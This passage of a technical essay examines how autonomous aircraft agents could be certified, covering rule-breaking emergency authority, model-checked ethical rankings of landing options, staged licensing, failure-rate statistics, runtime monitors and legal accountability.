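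Accident reports are a good source of such situations if the examiner changes the details, since the system may have been trained on the report. The simulation also has to reproduce what made the original confusing. When Airbus recreated flight 32 in a simulator, it failed whole systems instead of cutting individual wires, which may have changed the messages that appeared. That didn't matter for testing the aircraft's handling, but it could remove the difficulty from a test of airmanship, because the crew stopped to think when a message didn't seem to fit.

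## When the safe decision breaks a rule

### The pilot's authority to depart from the rules

The crew of Qantas flight 32 mostly followed standard procedures, but sometimes the safe decision breaks a rule, and aviation law allows for that. The American regulation, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, lets a pilot in command "deviate from any rule of this part" as far as needed to deal with an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action. The pilot must send the FAA a written report afterwards if it asks for one. The European rules of the air, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, have a similar exception for departures that are absolutely necessary for safety. AOPA's *Who's the Boss* calls the American version "permission, in advance, to break the rules" and compares it to the authority of sailing-ship captains.

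An agent that always obeyed the rules would therefore fall short of what the law expects of a pilot, yet it would pass every check for obedience. The authority also has limits, some of which are easy to write as formulas. For example, FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) requires a pilot who uses it to depart from a clearance to notify air traffic control as soon as possible and obtain an amended one. The first half of that duty could become:

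□(B offClearance ⇒ ◇[0,T] A notify(controller))

Whenever the agent believes it has departed from its clearance, it tells the controller within time T. The limit "as far as the emergency requires" is as hard to write as "as soon as possible" for the same reason. If a slight turn is enough to avoid a collision, the emergency doesn't justify leaving the assigned height as well.

For small unmanned aircraft, eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives the same authority to the remote pilot in command, who is a person, and neither regulation gives it to software. Road law can be stricter. Fisher and colleagues note that in Germany, at the time they wrote, drivers could not exceed the speed limit even to save a life, because speeding endangers somebody else.

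### Turning left when the rule says right

In 2011 Webster and colleagues gave their agent one such exception. Another aircraft approaches head-on, so the rule requires both to turn right. Then the other aircraft drops its left wing, which suggests that its pilot is about to turn left, toward the agent's right. If the agent obeys the rule, both aircraft will move to the same side, so a sensible pilot would turn left.

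The researchers added plans for this and rewrote the sensor unit, which had reported only that something was approaching head-on, to also report which way the other aircraft intended to go. The agent turns left if the other aircraft intends to go left, and right if it intends to go right or its intention is unknown.

The original head-on formula required a right turn every time, so the improved agent would fail it. Webster and colleagues replaced it with three properties, one for each report the sensor could give. They print only the formula for an intruder that intends to go right, but the other two presumably have the same form:

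□((B approaching ∧ B intention(right)) ⇒ B direction(right))

□((B approaching ∧ B intention(left)) ⇒ B direction(left))

□((B approaching ∧ B intention(unknown)) ⇒ B direction(right))

The agent passed all three and passed the aerodrome and taxi checks again. Webster and colleagues see no real conflict with the Rules of the Air, because all the rules are subject to interpretation and a human pilot would do much the same. The agent arguably breaks one rule to follow another, since the rules also require the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision.

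Still, the researchers changed the property after the agent failed it. That was reasonable here, because the original property was stricter than good flying requires, but an applicant could explain away any failure this way. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to validate the properties against the required standards of behaviour. It would help if pilots and the regulator agreed on the exceptions before anybody saw the agent's program, and if applicants had to submit every property their agent had failed, with the reason for replacing it.

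Another improvement would be to keep the old formula and write the exception into it:

□((B approaching ∧ ¬B intention(left)) ⇒ B direction(right))

This formula keeps the right turn as the default, so the agent must turn right if it believes an object is approaching but has no belief about the object's intention. The three separate formulas require nothing in that case. The agent must also delete an old report when the other pilot changes course, or it could believe the pilot has both intentions at once.

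A more serious difficulty is that the agent relies on the sensor unit to report the other pilot's intention. The model checker assumes that this report is right, so it would pass the agent however often the sensor was wrong. But a wing can drop because of a gust rather than a turn. Suppose, for illustration, that one pilot in a hundred wrongly turns left. The sensor reports 95% of those left turns, but it also reports a left turn for 5% of the pilots who are about to turn right. In 10,000 encounters, an agent that always turned right would choose the wrong side 100 times. An agent that trusted the sensor would choose the wrong side 500 times. In 5 of those cases the sensor would have missed a left turn, and in the other 495 it would have reported one that wasn't coming. With these numbers, the exception improves safety only if the rate of false reports is below about 1%.

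### Rules and the principles above them

The 2020 framework by Fisher and colleagues separates routine rule-following from decisions like these by dividing an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles low-level control, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows written rules such as the Rules of the Air. The principles layer takes over in exceptional situations that no regulation covers, and applies general principles with priorities among them. Their example of a principle in flying is airmanship.

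In the paper's geofence example, an operator sends a doomed unmanned aircraft across a boundary to spare a town. If an agent made the decision, the reactions layer would keep the aircraft gliding steadily and the rules layer would keep it outside the fenced area. The principles layer would override the boundary because protecting people has priority, and would have the agent warn air traffic control.

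This division lets the examiner check normal flight against the rules without writing exceptions into every formula. It also helps an investigator find out why an aircraft broke a rule. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. An aircraft that crosses the boundary because its map is out of date needs a new map, while one that crosses it to spare a town may need no repair.

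The 2011 left turn belongs in the rules layer because programmers foresaw the situation and wrote a plan for it. The principles layer is for situations without a suitable plan. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer by running it and observing its behavior, although researchers had already applied model checking to ethical decisions.

### Choosing when every plan breaks something

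Research on machine ethics often classes each choice as ethical or unethical, as Luckcuck notes, but that doesn't help an agent whose options are all bad. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built an agent that ranks such options. They assume that its ordinary plans obey the Rules of the Air. When no ordinary plan applies, or one has failed, the agent requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the concerns it risks violating, such as not hitting people or obeying the low-flying rule. Each concern has a numerical rank, and a higher number means a worse violation.

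The agent compares two plans by their worst violations. If these have the same rank, it counts how many violations of that rank each plan has, and if the plans are still equal, it moves down to the next rank. The researchers tried this on three scenarios that they developed with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one of them, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. The planner offers three options:

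| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent rejects the field with people because it is the only option with a rank 5 violation. The road and the field with power lines each have one rank 4 violation. The field with power lines also has a rank 3 violation and the road does not, so the agent lands on the road.

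In another scenario, an intruder flies straight at the aircraft and takes no evasive action. The agent turns right, as the rule requires, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers a left turn, a return to base and an emergency landing. Turning left violates only the right-turn rule (2). Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (4). The emergency landing also risks a collision with an aircraft, as well as hitting objects on the ground (3) and breaking the low-flying rule (2). The agent turns left, the intruder follows, and the agent returns to base.

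Dennis and colleagues applied model checking only to the intruder scenario. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so the checker explored every order in which the agent might try the plans. There was one property for each of the four concerns. With the names shortened, the property for objects on the ground is:

□(B concern(ground) ⇒ B othersViolate(ground, aircraft))

Whenever the agent chooses a plan that risks hitting something on the ground, every plan it has not yet tried risks either that or a collision with an aircraft. The agent passed all four checks, which each covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

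The four properties would not rule out one kind of bad choice. Suppose the agent has already tried turning left and then picks the emergency landing instead of returning to base. Under all four properties, a possible collision with an aircraft is a sufficient fault in the remaining plan, and returning to base has that fault. The agent would therefore pass, even though the landing adds two further violations. Dennis and colleagues say that more properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

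They left open how well the method would scale. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) reports that checking four properties in the same researchers' fuller 2016 study took four days. That is acceptable for an examination before the aircraft enters service, but it would be far too slow if the ranking or the context changed during a flight and the agent had to be checked again. Nallur expects such changes as unmanned aircraft take on more kinds of work.

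In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe another emergency landing, in which an empty field may also be available. The checker tried every combination of four landing sites and confirmed, for example, that the agent lands on a public road only when no empty field is available.

Researchers have used similar methods outside aviation. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a robot that simulates the outcomes of its possible actions and chooses among them based on how bad each outcome is and whether a human or a robot suffers it. In a later robot study that Dennis and Fisher describe, the checker tried every way two or three possible tasks could compare under Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Whenever the robot chose a task that broke the third law, which requires it to protect itself, every alternative broke the first or second.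 *Formal Raising* (2026) cites a study by Ghosh and Smith that applied deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to an autonomous aircraft in changing surroundings. *Formal Raising* itself proposes a priority structure that developers can adjust, with explanations of how it resolved each conflict.

### Recognising the exception

Permission to break rules is the widest power an agent can have. It applies to any rule in the relevant part of the law and depends on the agent's own belief that there is an emergency. If that belief is wrong, the agent may break rules that were keeping everybody safe. Human pilots can make the same mistake, but a fault in an agent's program could cause it on every aircraft that runs the program.

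Dennis and colleagues restrict this power by letting the agent consider unlawful plans only after it has exhausted its lawful ones. This restriction is easy to check and doesn't require a general ability to recognise emergencies. But trying the lawful plan first takes time. In the left-turn example, an agent built this way would turn right and consider turning left only if the intruder was still on a collision course. Two aircraft closing at 300 knots from 20,000 feet apart have about 40 seconds before they meet. In the 2014 simulator study, the agent's aircraft took almost 13 seconds to complete its avoiding turn, so a mistaken first turn could use up a third of the available time.

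The agent also relies on the planner's labels. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveys systems of this kind and reports that the case studies either used very simple methods to assess the situation or had an oracle supply the facts. In the aircraft scenarios, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand, so the agent never had to find out whether the road was empty. If a real planner overlooked the people in a field, the agent could land there and still satisfy every property about its ranking. Dennis and Fisher propose a separate component for each kind of harm, which would gather evidence about it. An examiner could then measure, for instance, how often the component responsible for people fails to detect them.

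Critics also object that nobody can list the exceptions in advance. Nallur argues that rules fixed beforehand cover only the situations their designer anticipated, and that an autonomous agent has to cope with others. A ranking of harms partly avoids this problem, because there are far fewer kinds of harm than kinds of emergency. Dennis and colleagues start with four general concerns: harm to people, harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. An unforeseen emergency will usually threaten one of these.

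Somebody still has to work out what each concern means in a particular situation. Moving ten metres to the left is usually harmless in flight but might hit someone when the aircraft is on the ground. Dennis and colleagues give each phase of flight its own list of concrete concerns, and assume that the designers know all the phases and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two phases overlapped, the agent could face two concerns from different lists with no way to tell which is worse. In an unknown situation it would have no list at all. They suggest that another program with knowledge of the situation could then translate the general concerns into concrete ones, but this moves the problem to that program. So a ranking can cover unforeseen emergencies in principle, but recognising which harms an unfamiliar plan risks may still take the tacit skill of an experienced pilot.

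### Ranking the harms

Supporters of a ranking can point out that it gives an examiner more information than any pilot does. No examiner asks a student pilot to rank power lines, parked cars and people, and a student's answer might not predict what they would do if an engine failed. An examiner can read an agent's ranking and check that the agent follows it in every modelled case. If the regulator dislikes the order, the developer can change it before the aircraft flies.

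This is a good argument for having a ranking, but the one Dennis and colleagues use is cruder than a pilot's judgment. It records only whether a plan risks violating a concern, not how likely or how serious the violation would be. A remote chance of hitting one person therefore counts the same as a near certainty of hitting twenty, and either outweighs any amount of damage to infrastructure. A pilot would probably choose a field with one person at the far end over a road beside a hospital's power supply, but under the ranking in the table the agent would choose the road. Giving each possible harm a severity score and a probability, which Fisher and colleagues suggest as one possibility, would handle this better. But the agent would then need good estimates of the probabilities, and a regulator would find it harder to tell from a page of numbers what the aircraft would do.

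A written ranking can also contain mistakes. In the third scenario from *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead. The text ranks a collision with the manned aircraft as the worst outcome and damage to the agent's own aircraft as the least bad, so the agent turns left into the runway lights. The program printed in the paper has these ranks in the opposite order. This is probably a printing mistake, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. But an agent that applied the printed ranks by the paper's method would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. Nallur similarly warned that a typing error could completely reverse a robot's priorities while leaving its program valid.

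Model checking will catch the reversed ranks if the examiner writes the intended order separately, because the agent will fail as soon as it chooses the manned aircraft over the runway lights. If the examiner derives the properties from the program's own ranking, the agent will pass, because its choices match that ranking even though the order is wrong.

### Who sets the ranking

The agent that Dennis and colleagues describe chooses among plans using a ranking that people set. Their paper ranks damage to the aircraft in two different ways. The general list treats it as worse than damage to other property, but the brake-failure and low-fuel scenarios treat it as the least serious concern. The difference doesn't affect any of the choices in those scenarios, but in another emergency it could decide whether the agent sacrifices its own aircraft or somebody's barn. A manufacturer or owner has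 an obvious interest in protecting the aircraft, which is a reason for the regulator to set the order. Legal responsibility for decisions made under that order is a separate matter.

Dennis and colleagues prefer that the agent not reveal its ranking to the outside planner. Secrecy could help against a malicious intruder, who might be able to force the aircraft home by flying at it if they knew the ranking. The regulator would still need to see the ranking, and people who live under the flight path have a fair claim to know at least its main priorities.

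Getting the affected people to approve a ranking isn't enough either. In their 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone if there was a fire at night. They had programmed it with the ethical principle of double effect, which, among other conditions, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Having the lights on counted as a bad effect, scored at −1, because it used electricity, while people's safety was scored at 10. But people needed the lights to see their way out, so the bad effect was a means to the good one, and the system ruled out the evacuation. Each part of the description looked reasonable, and the researchers had not foreseen the result. When they first published the system, its developers could not agree on how to fix the example.

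Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking specific scenarios as well as whether the program follows its ethical theory. For the smart home, this meant checking that it always evacuates in a fire, whatever else is true. A regulator could collect similar cases for aircraft, with answers agreed by pilots and members of the public, and require every agent to pass them. For cases with no agreed answer, the regulator could publish an order of priority and explain it, or allow several.

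Dennis and Fisher also consider systems that learn their users' values over time. They suggest that such a system could recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag any preferences that conflict with them. An aircraft's users would be its owner and passengers, but the ranking also determines what happens to people on the ground, who had no part in the decision to fly.

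## Licensing by flight tests, logged hours and limited privileges

An examiner can't check every decision a human pilot might make. The applicant flies with an instructor, then alone, then with the examiner, and receives a licence with limits. In the United States, for example, a new private pilot may not carry passengers for hire and needs a further rating to fly in cloud. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) describes staged approval as already normal for drivers, pilots and maritime operators. An aircraft's decision-making agent could likewise start with a narrow licence and gain privileges as its record grows. This would also work for a learned component, whose reasoning a model checker can't analyse.

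### A licence that widens with the evidence

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the US Department of Defense, developed this idea for systems that may keep learning in service. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) judged conventional testing inadequate for such systems. Tests of an ordinary machine mainly have to show that it carries out commands. An autonomous system chooses its own actions, in more situations than anyone could test and in surroundings that can't be fully predicted. Its parts can interact in ways nobody designed, and it may misunderstand the people it works with. If it learns, it may later respond differently to an input it handled well in the test. Tate and colleagues therefore expect testing to continue after the system enters service.

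The developer collects evidence and uses it to argue for specific claims, such as that the aircraft will not hit obstacles, rather than relying on one final test. The evidence can include formal proofs, test results, earlier approval of related claims, and the system's service record in similar conditions.

Testers also need a standard of good behaviour that is independent of the system. Tate and colleagues call this a normative oracle and compare it to an answer key, a grader and a score. The oracle can judge a decision without knowing the best one in advance. For example, it is easy to see that a vehicle has got stuck, even if finding a path through rough ground is hard. For some kinds of behaviour, the oracle may be a panel of experts, which would suit airmanship.

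Besides scoring well, a system must let testers determine why it acted as it did. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a requirement not to crash into trees. If a system hit a tree, testers would have to be able to tell whether it failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it, planned a bad path around it, or chose to hit it to avoid something worse. Tate argues that this matters because a system that acts well for the right reasons is more likely to act well in untested situations. Testers can get this information fairly easily from an agent with stored beliefs and plans, but not from a neural network.

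The licence would specify the missions, conditions and degree of human supervision that the evidence covers. In the IDA's example, high wind makes it harder for a reconnaissance drone to hold its path and estimate its speed, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. The drone might first get a licence for light wind over flat ground. The next licences would allow heavier wind or obstacles, but not both, and only the final one would cover general use. Testing each condition separately wouldn't justify the full licence, because the danger comes from the combination.

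People who practise in easy conditions get better at driving in general. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle argue in the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* that self-driving cars don't improve this way, because a car either has the hardware and software for snow or it doesn't. They would still allow a provisional licence that excluded snow until an updated car passed an unrestricted test. Tate and colleagues are more hopeful that success in easier operations can add confidence in harder ones. Both views can be right, because a thousand calm flights are good evidence about navigation software that the drone also uses in a gale, but not about how it handles the strong wind.

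A licence could also become more limited or lapse. After the system learned something or received an upgrade, testers would repeat earlier tests (regression testing) to check that it could still do what it did before. If its range of safe operation had narrowed, the operator might reset the system to its original state. An onboard monitor could also trigger a recall if the system's decisions drifted from the standard.

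Developers can use formal methods early in this scheme, because some properties can be proved before the first flight. The conditions assumed in a proof then become natural limits on the licence. The framework's companion volume, also by Tate and colleagues, discusses statistical model checking, which runs a simulation many times with random inputs to estimate the probability that a property holds. An ordinary model check gives a guarantee about the model instead of a probability.

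The framework is closer to a research plan than to a working procedure. Tate and colleagues found few concrete ways, even in the safety literature, to combine approvals of separate modules into approval of a whole system.

### Breaking down a naval pilot's judgment

Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, applied a similar idea to one task in US naval aviation, landing a large helicopter on unprepared ground. The Navy approves aircraft through engineering analysis but qualifies pilots through what Costello and Xu call a trust process. A candidate completes a syllabus, gains experience on the aircraft and passes an oral board. The commanding officer then has to trust the candidate to use good judgment when things go wrong. The syllabus flights for this kind of landing total 36 hours over 17 events.

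Naval pilots use a checklist called SWEEP, for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. Costello and Xu interviewed senior officers, followed junior pilots through qualification, and turned the checklist into eight yes-or-no assessments:

| Assessment | Proposed limit for an H-60 helicopter |
|---|---|
| Size | A circle 75 feet across |
| Slope | 5 degrees forward or aft, 2 degrees to either side |
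| Obstructions | Nothing in the circle that would hinder a safe landing |
| Wind | Headwind of 2 to 20 knots, crosswind below 5 knots |
| Power | A margin of 10% throughout the approach |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet |
| Way in | A valid route to a hover point above the site |
| Escape route | A valid route back to the starting point |

Only one of the 256 possible combinations of eight yes-or-no answers permits a landing. If a condition fails during the approach, the helicopter flies the escape route back to the starting point and looks for another site, or returns to base when fuel runs low. The Navy would be certifying what the helicopter will not do, and within those limits the system may decide for itself. For example, on an empty football field at sea level in calm air, it could land anywhere between the 15-yard lines, and nobody would have to predict the exact spot.

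Costello and Xu expressed the conditions in PVS, a theorem prover, and tried them on 11 imaginary landing sites. The model accepted the one site that met every condition and rejected the other ten, which each failed one. Costello and Xu say this doesn't verify any software. Four naval commanders with authority to qualify pilots agreed that the assessments would be enough to qualify a system for the task, provided the assumptions held. One assumption is that the system can tell a dangerous obstruction from a harmless one. The table gives no number for that, so it leaves much of the pilot's judgment unquantified.

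### Landings in Virginia and in the desert

In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu analysed 21 flights that a UH-1 helicopter made between December 2017 and May 2018. The helicopter's decision engine, built by Aurora Flight Sciences, used a laser scanner to choose landing spots. A qualified test pilot was on board for every flight, ready to take over.

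The researchers treated six flights at a Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, as a developmental test, which determines whether a system meets its contract. They required 25 autonomous landings with no safety problems and no approaches that the pilot had to abort because the system had broken a requirement. The test team placed equipment cases on the ground as obstacles and drove a golf cart into the landing zone during approaches. The helicopter landed 33 times without a safety problem, and it broke off its approach when the cart appeared. Its main weakness was that it stopped searching once it found an acceptable spot. It chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground, and each time the pilot moved to a better one.

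The other 15 flights, at a desert base in California, were an operational test, which checks whether a system can do its job in the field. Marines chose the landing zones. The helicopter made 46 autonomous landings, one of them in dust so thick that the pilot considered it a full brownout. But the system treated objects 11 inches high as obstacles, even shrubs and tumbleweeds that the rotor would have blown aside. On the first flight it accepted only two of four sites, though the pilot thought the helicopter could have landed at the others with good judgment and crew coordination. On a later flight, Marines marked the landing spot with sandbags, as they would for any pilot, but the system treated the sandbags as an obstruction and chose another spot. When Marines elsewhere needed water, the pilot had to land by hand because the system couldn't find a spot among the foliage.

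None of the system's decisions would have been unsafe. Even so, the senior officers who reviewed the results all agreed that it wasn't capable of making decisions reserved for qualified pilots. Costello and colleagues concluded that the system was unsuitable for the mission and that the Navy would not clear it.

Aurora had built the helicopter as a demonstration with wide safety margins, and it erred towards caution, but a pilot who leaves Marines without water has still failed at the job. Better programming might have solved the problem with the bushes, but to handle the sandbags, the system needed to know what people meant by them. The Quantico flights revealed neither problem because the testers had chosen the obstacles.

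### What forty clean hours can prove

In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust than technical checklists. How much trust a clean record deserves can partly be calculated.

Suppose failures happen at an average rate of λ per hour, independently of one another. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

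e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate means that if the true rate were above the bound, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

Forty hours is a common minimum for a private licence, but flying that long without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below 0.075 per hour, or one failure every 13 hours. The 79 helicopter landings rule out a failure rate above about 4% per landing. The pass mark of 25 landings would have ruled out only rates above about 11%.

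Aviation usually limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours, according to Fisher, Collins and colleagues in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*. Demonstrating that rate would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such reliability. They also found that reliability growth models, which project future failures from the history of testing and repair, still require excessive testing.

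Simulation could supply the hours. Ten thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would simulate three billion hours in under two weeks. But the result would apply to the simulated world, and a mistake in the simulator would affect every hour.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to treating software failures as random, as if programs wore out like hardware. A faulty program fails whenever the conditions that trigger its fault arise. The usual answer is that those conditions arise unpredictably, so an aircraft can still have a failure rate on a given kind of flight. Test flights then bound the rate only for flights of the same kind, so forty hours in calm weather bound it only for calm weather. Successive hours on the same route may also be so alike that forty of them count for much less than forty separate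 trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a method for assessors who doubt that successive tests are independent.

Evidence from other sources can reduce the number of flight hours needed. The 2020 study of operational testing describes a method in which assessors state only part of what they believe, and the calculation assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with it. Suppose an examiner wants 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 hours, and is already 90% confident from proofs and simulations that it fails no more than once in 100,000. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is just over one in 10,000. The odds in the agent's favour start at 9 to 1 and, after n hours without a failure, become 9e^(0.00009n) to 1. They reach 19 to 1,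 or 95%, after about 8,300 hours, compared with the 30,000 hours the examiner would need without the earlier evidence.

The same calculation helps explain why authorities accept 40 hours from a human. Forty clean hours would raise the examiner's confidence only from 90% to 90.03%, so nearly all the confidence in a new pilot has to come from elsewhere, mostly from the many earlier pilots who had similar training and went on to fly acceptably. The student shares their eyesight, common sense and wish to survive, and must be old enough to have some maturity. The 40 hours are meant as training, in which the student makes mistakes and an instructor corrects them, not as a clean record. The new pilot then flies one aircraft at a time, usually a small one, under a limited licence.

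A new kind of agent has no such predecessors. Careful engineering and model checking can provide some of the missing confidence, but it is hard to justify a particular number for it. In the example, an examiner who started with 99% confidence would require no flight hours.

### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have a much longer record than any autonomous aircraft's agent. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo had logged 200 million miles with two deaths by February 2026. That is 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.1 on American roads in 2025.

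But with two deaths, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3.1 per 100 million miles, so those figures can't show whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The record is also short by aviation's standard. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, 200 million miles is 10 million hours, about 0.3% of three billion hours.

A good average can also hide a recurring fault. Bauranov reports that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in a single school year. A regulator using the IDA framework could narrow the licence, for instance by keeping the cars off school bus routes until the company demonstrated a fix. This restriction would be reasonable even with a good average, because most of the miles counted are driven with no school bus in sight.

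All these calculations depend on honest records. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her 20 feet. Cruise's crash report left out the dragging. Honest records can also be unclear. If they leave uncertain which kinds of failure occurred, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends that an assessor calculate the confidence for each possibility and use the lowest.

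### Updates and shared faults

American private pilots must complete a review with an instructor every two years. The instructor can assume that a pilot who flew well two years ago still has most of the same habits. A software update may change an agent's behaviour abruptly, so the updated agent is arguably a new candidate for a licence. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) includes regression tests after every change among the principles it draws from US defence policy.

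Suppose a thousand aircraft each fly three hours a day, and the developer updates their agent every month. If the examiner restarts the count with each update, no version logs more than about 90,000 hours. Even a month without failures would bound the failure rate at only about one in 30,000 hours. The examiner could count hours from earlier versions if the developer proved that an update changed only, say, the wording of radio calls. This is much harder to prove for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one behaviour can alter others.

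Every copy of an agent also has the same faults. An agent that misunderstands a marker made of sandbags will do so on every aircraft that runs the same version, whereas if one pilot misunderstands the marker, other pilots can still land beside it. But one correction can repair every copy of the agent.

Bauranov wants road regulators to copy how aviation responds to accidents. After the crash of Air France flight 447, aviation authorities required airline pilots around the world to train for high-altitude stalls, and Airbus replaced the speed probes on all its A330s and A340s. Under Bauranov's proposal, if one company's car behaved dangerously, the regulator would order every company to test for that behaviour and demonstrate a fix by a deadline. A regulator of pilot agents could do the same by adding a test scenario after each serious incident, and a formula if the agent's decision was at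 fault.

### A monitor with a simple way out

Another way to limit the damage from an unproven agent is to run a simpler program beside it that checks the aircraft's condition against fixed limits. When the agent is about to exceed a limit, this monitor switches control to a simple safe behaviour, such as the helicopter's escape route. The IDA's companion volume discusses one such design, called Simplex, and Costello and Adams point to an industry standard for these monitors, ASTM F3269. The examiner can check a small monitor thoroughly even if the agent is a neural network too large to check.

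Monitors can also watch the equipment. Fisher, Collins and colleagues give the example of a sensor that should report 20 times a second. If the rate drops to 10, the agent can tell the operator and rely on other sensors. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong readings is harder to detect. Costello's dissertation, *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, argues that as sensors degrade, they eventually stop supporting sound decisions. It uses simulation to demonstrate an objective measure of whether a system still has enough information for its task.

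A monitor would greatly reduce the testing needed if it failed independently of the agent. If the agent exceeds a limit once in a thousand hours and the monitor misses one such case in a million, multiplying the two rates gives one uncaught failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for separately written programs at such low failure rates. Sharing a sensor would plainly make the failures dependent, because if the laser scanner misses a cable, both the agent and the monitor will treat the landing site as clear.

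The monitor also needs its own tests. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's transponder software. Developers had turned a test for misaligned data into part of the aircraft's own error handling, but they set no standard for the new error handler and didn't monitor it during testing. As a result, they didn't know how often the errors occurred or how long the system took to recover.

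The fallback also has to be safe in the circumstances that trigger it. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian because it began to pull over after the collision. That is usually a sensible response to a crash, but the software hadn't detected that she was under the car. An aircraft has fewer simple options, because it can't stop in the air unless it can hover, and even hovering uses fuel. An escape route that was clear when the approach began may also be blocked by the time it is needed.

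### Which faults each method finds

Model checking found the old fuel reading in the Executive's memory. Thousands of real flights with full tanks would have missed it, as the simulated ones did. Flight testing revealed the mistake involving the sandbags, which a model checker could have caught only if somebody had first thought to write a requirement about sandbags, and anyone who had thought of that could have told the programmers directly.

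A model checker covers even rare combinations of messages that aircraft might not meet in a century, but passing the check is no evidence that the environment model is right. Real flights include conditions the modellers left out, but they are only a sample, so even a long record without failures is consistent with a failure rate far above one in a billion.

The methods also differ in how easily they can be repeated after an update. The longest check of the Executive's fuel rule took about two hours, so a developer could repeat it overnight for every new version, but could not refly 90,000 hours in that time. For an agent that changes often, it makes sense to recheck the decisions with each version and to keep the sensors and flight controls unchanged for as long as possible, so that their flight record remains valid.

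If flight-test hours are limited, the examiner should use them mainly to test the checker's assumptions, such as how often the sensors miss another aircraft and how quickly the real aircraft turns. Some flights should take place at sites the developers didn't choose, with people on the ground who haven't been told how the system works.

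## Who would issue the licence and who would answer for the flight

### What a licence does besides attesting skill

A licence shows that a pilot can fly, but it also attaches a person to the flight. If an aircraft breaks a rule, the authorities know whom to ask about it, and they can prosecute that person or take the licence away. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, obliges governments to ensure the prosecution of "all persons violating" their flight rules. Breaking the Rules of the Air is accordingly an offence in Britain, as the Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* (2024) explains. (The Law Commission recommends law reform in England and Wales, and this was a consultation paper.)

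The pilot in command has final authority over the flight and is responsible for it "whether manipulating the controls or not". A captain still answers for the flight while the copilot or the autopilot is flying. Because the law already separates controlling an aircraft from answering for it, software can take over much of the controlling without making it unclear who is responsible, as long as a person is in command.

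In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a paper for the standards body ASTM International, Blanks, Cook and colleagues distinguish three ideas that people often confuse. Authority is the power to give orders or make decisions. Responsibility is the duty to complete a task. Accountability is the obligation to answer for what happened. They think people can delegate authority and responsibility to software. But even though some of them work for companies that develop pilotless aircraft, they think accountability has to stay with a human or an organisation of humans.

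An agent could partly account for a flight, because an investigator could use a log of its beliefs and plans to trace which belief led to which action. The Qantas crew could not provide such a record once the voice recorder had overwritten their discussions. But the agent lacks one incentive that encourages pilots to take care, which is the prospect of losing their livelihood along with their licence.

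A licence also gives the pilot some independence from the operator, the company that employs the pilot and runs the flights. A captain who thinks there is too little fuel can refuse to leave, and an operator that insists is asking the captain to risk a career and possibly a life. An agent uses whatever fuel reserve has been entered and will not object if it is too low. If the operator can change the reserve, it may lower it to avoid cancellations.

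| What a pilot's licence does | Could an approved agent fill the role? | Who would have to do the rest |
|---|---|---|
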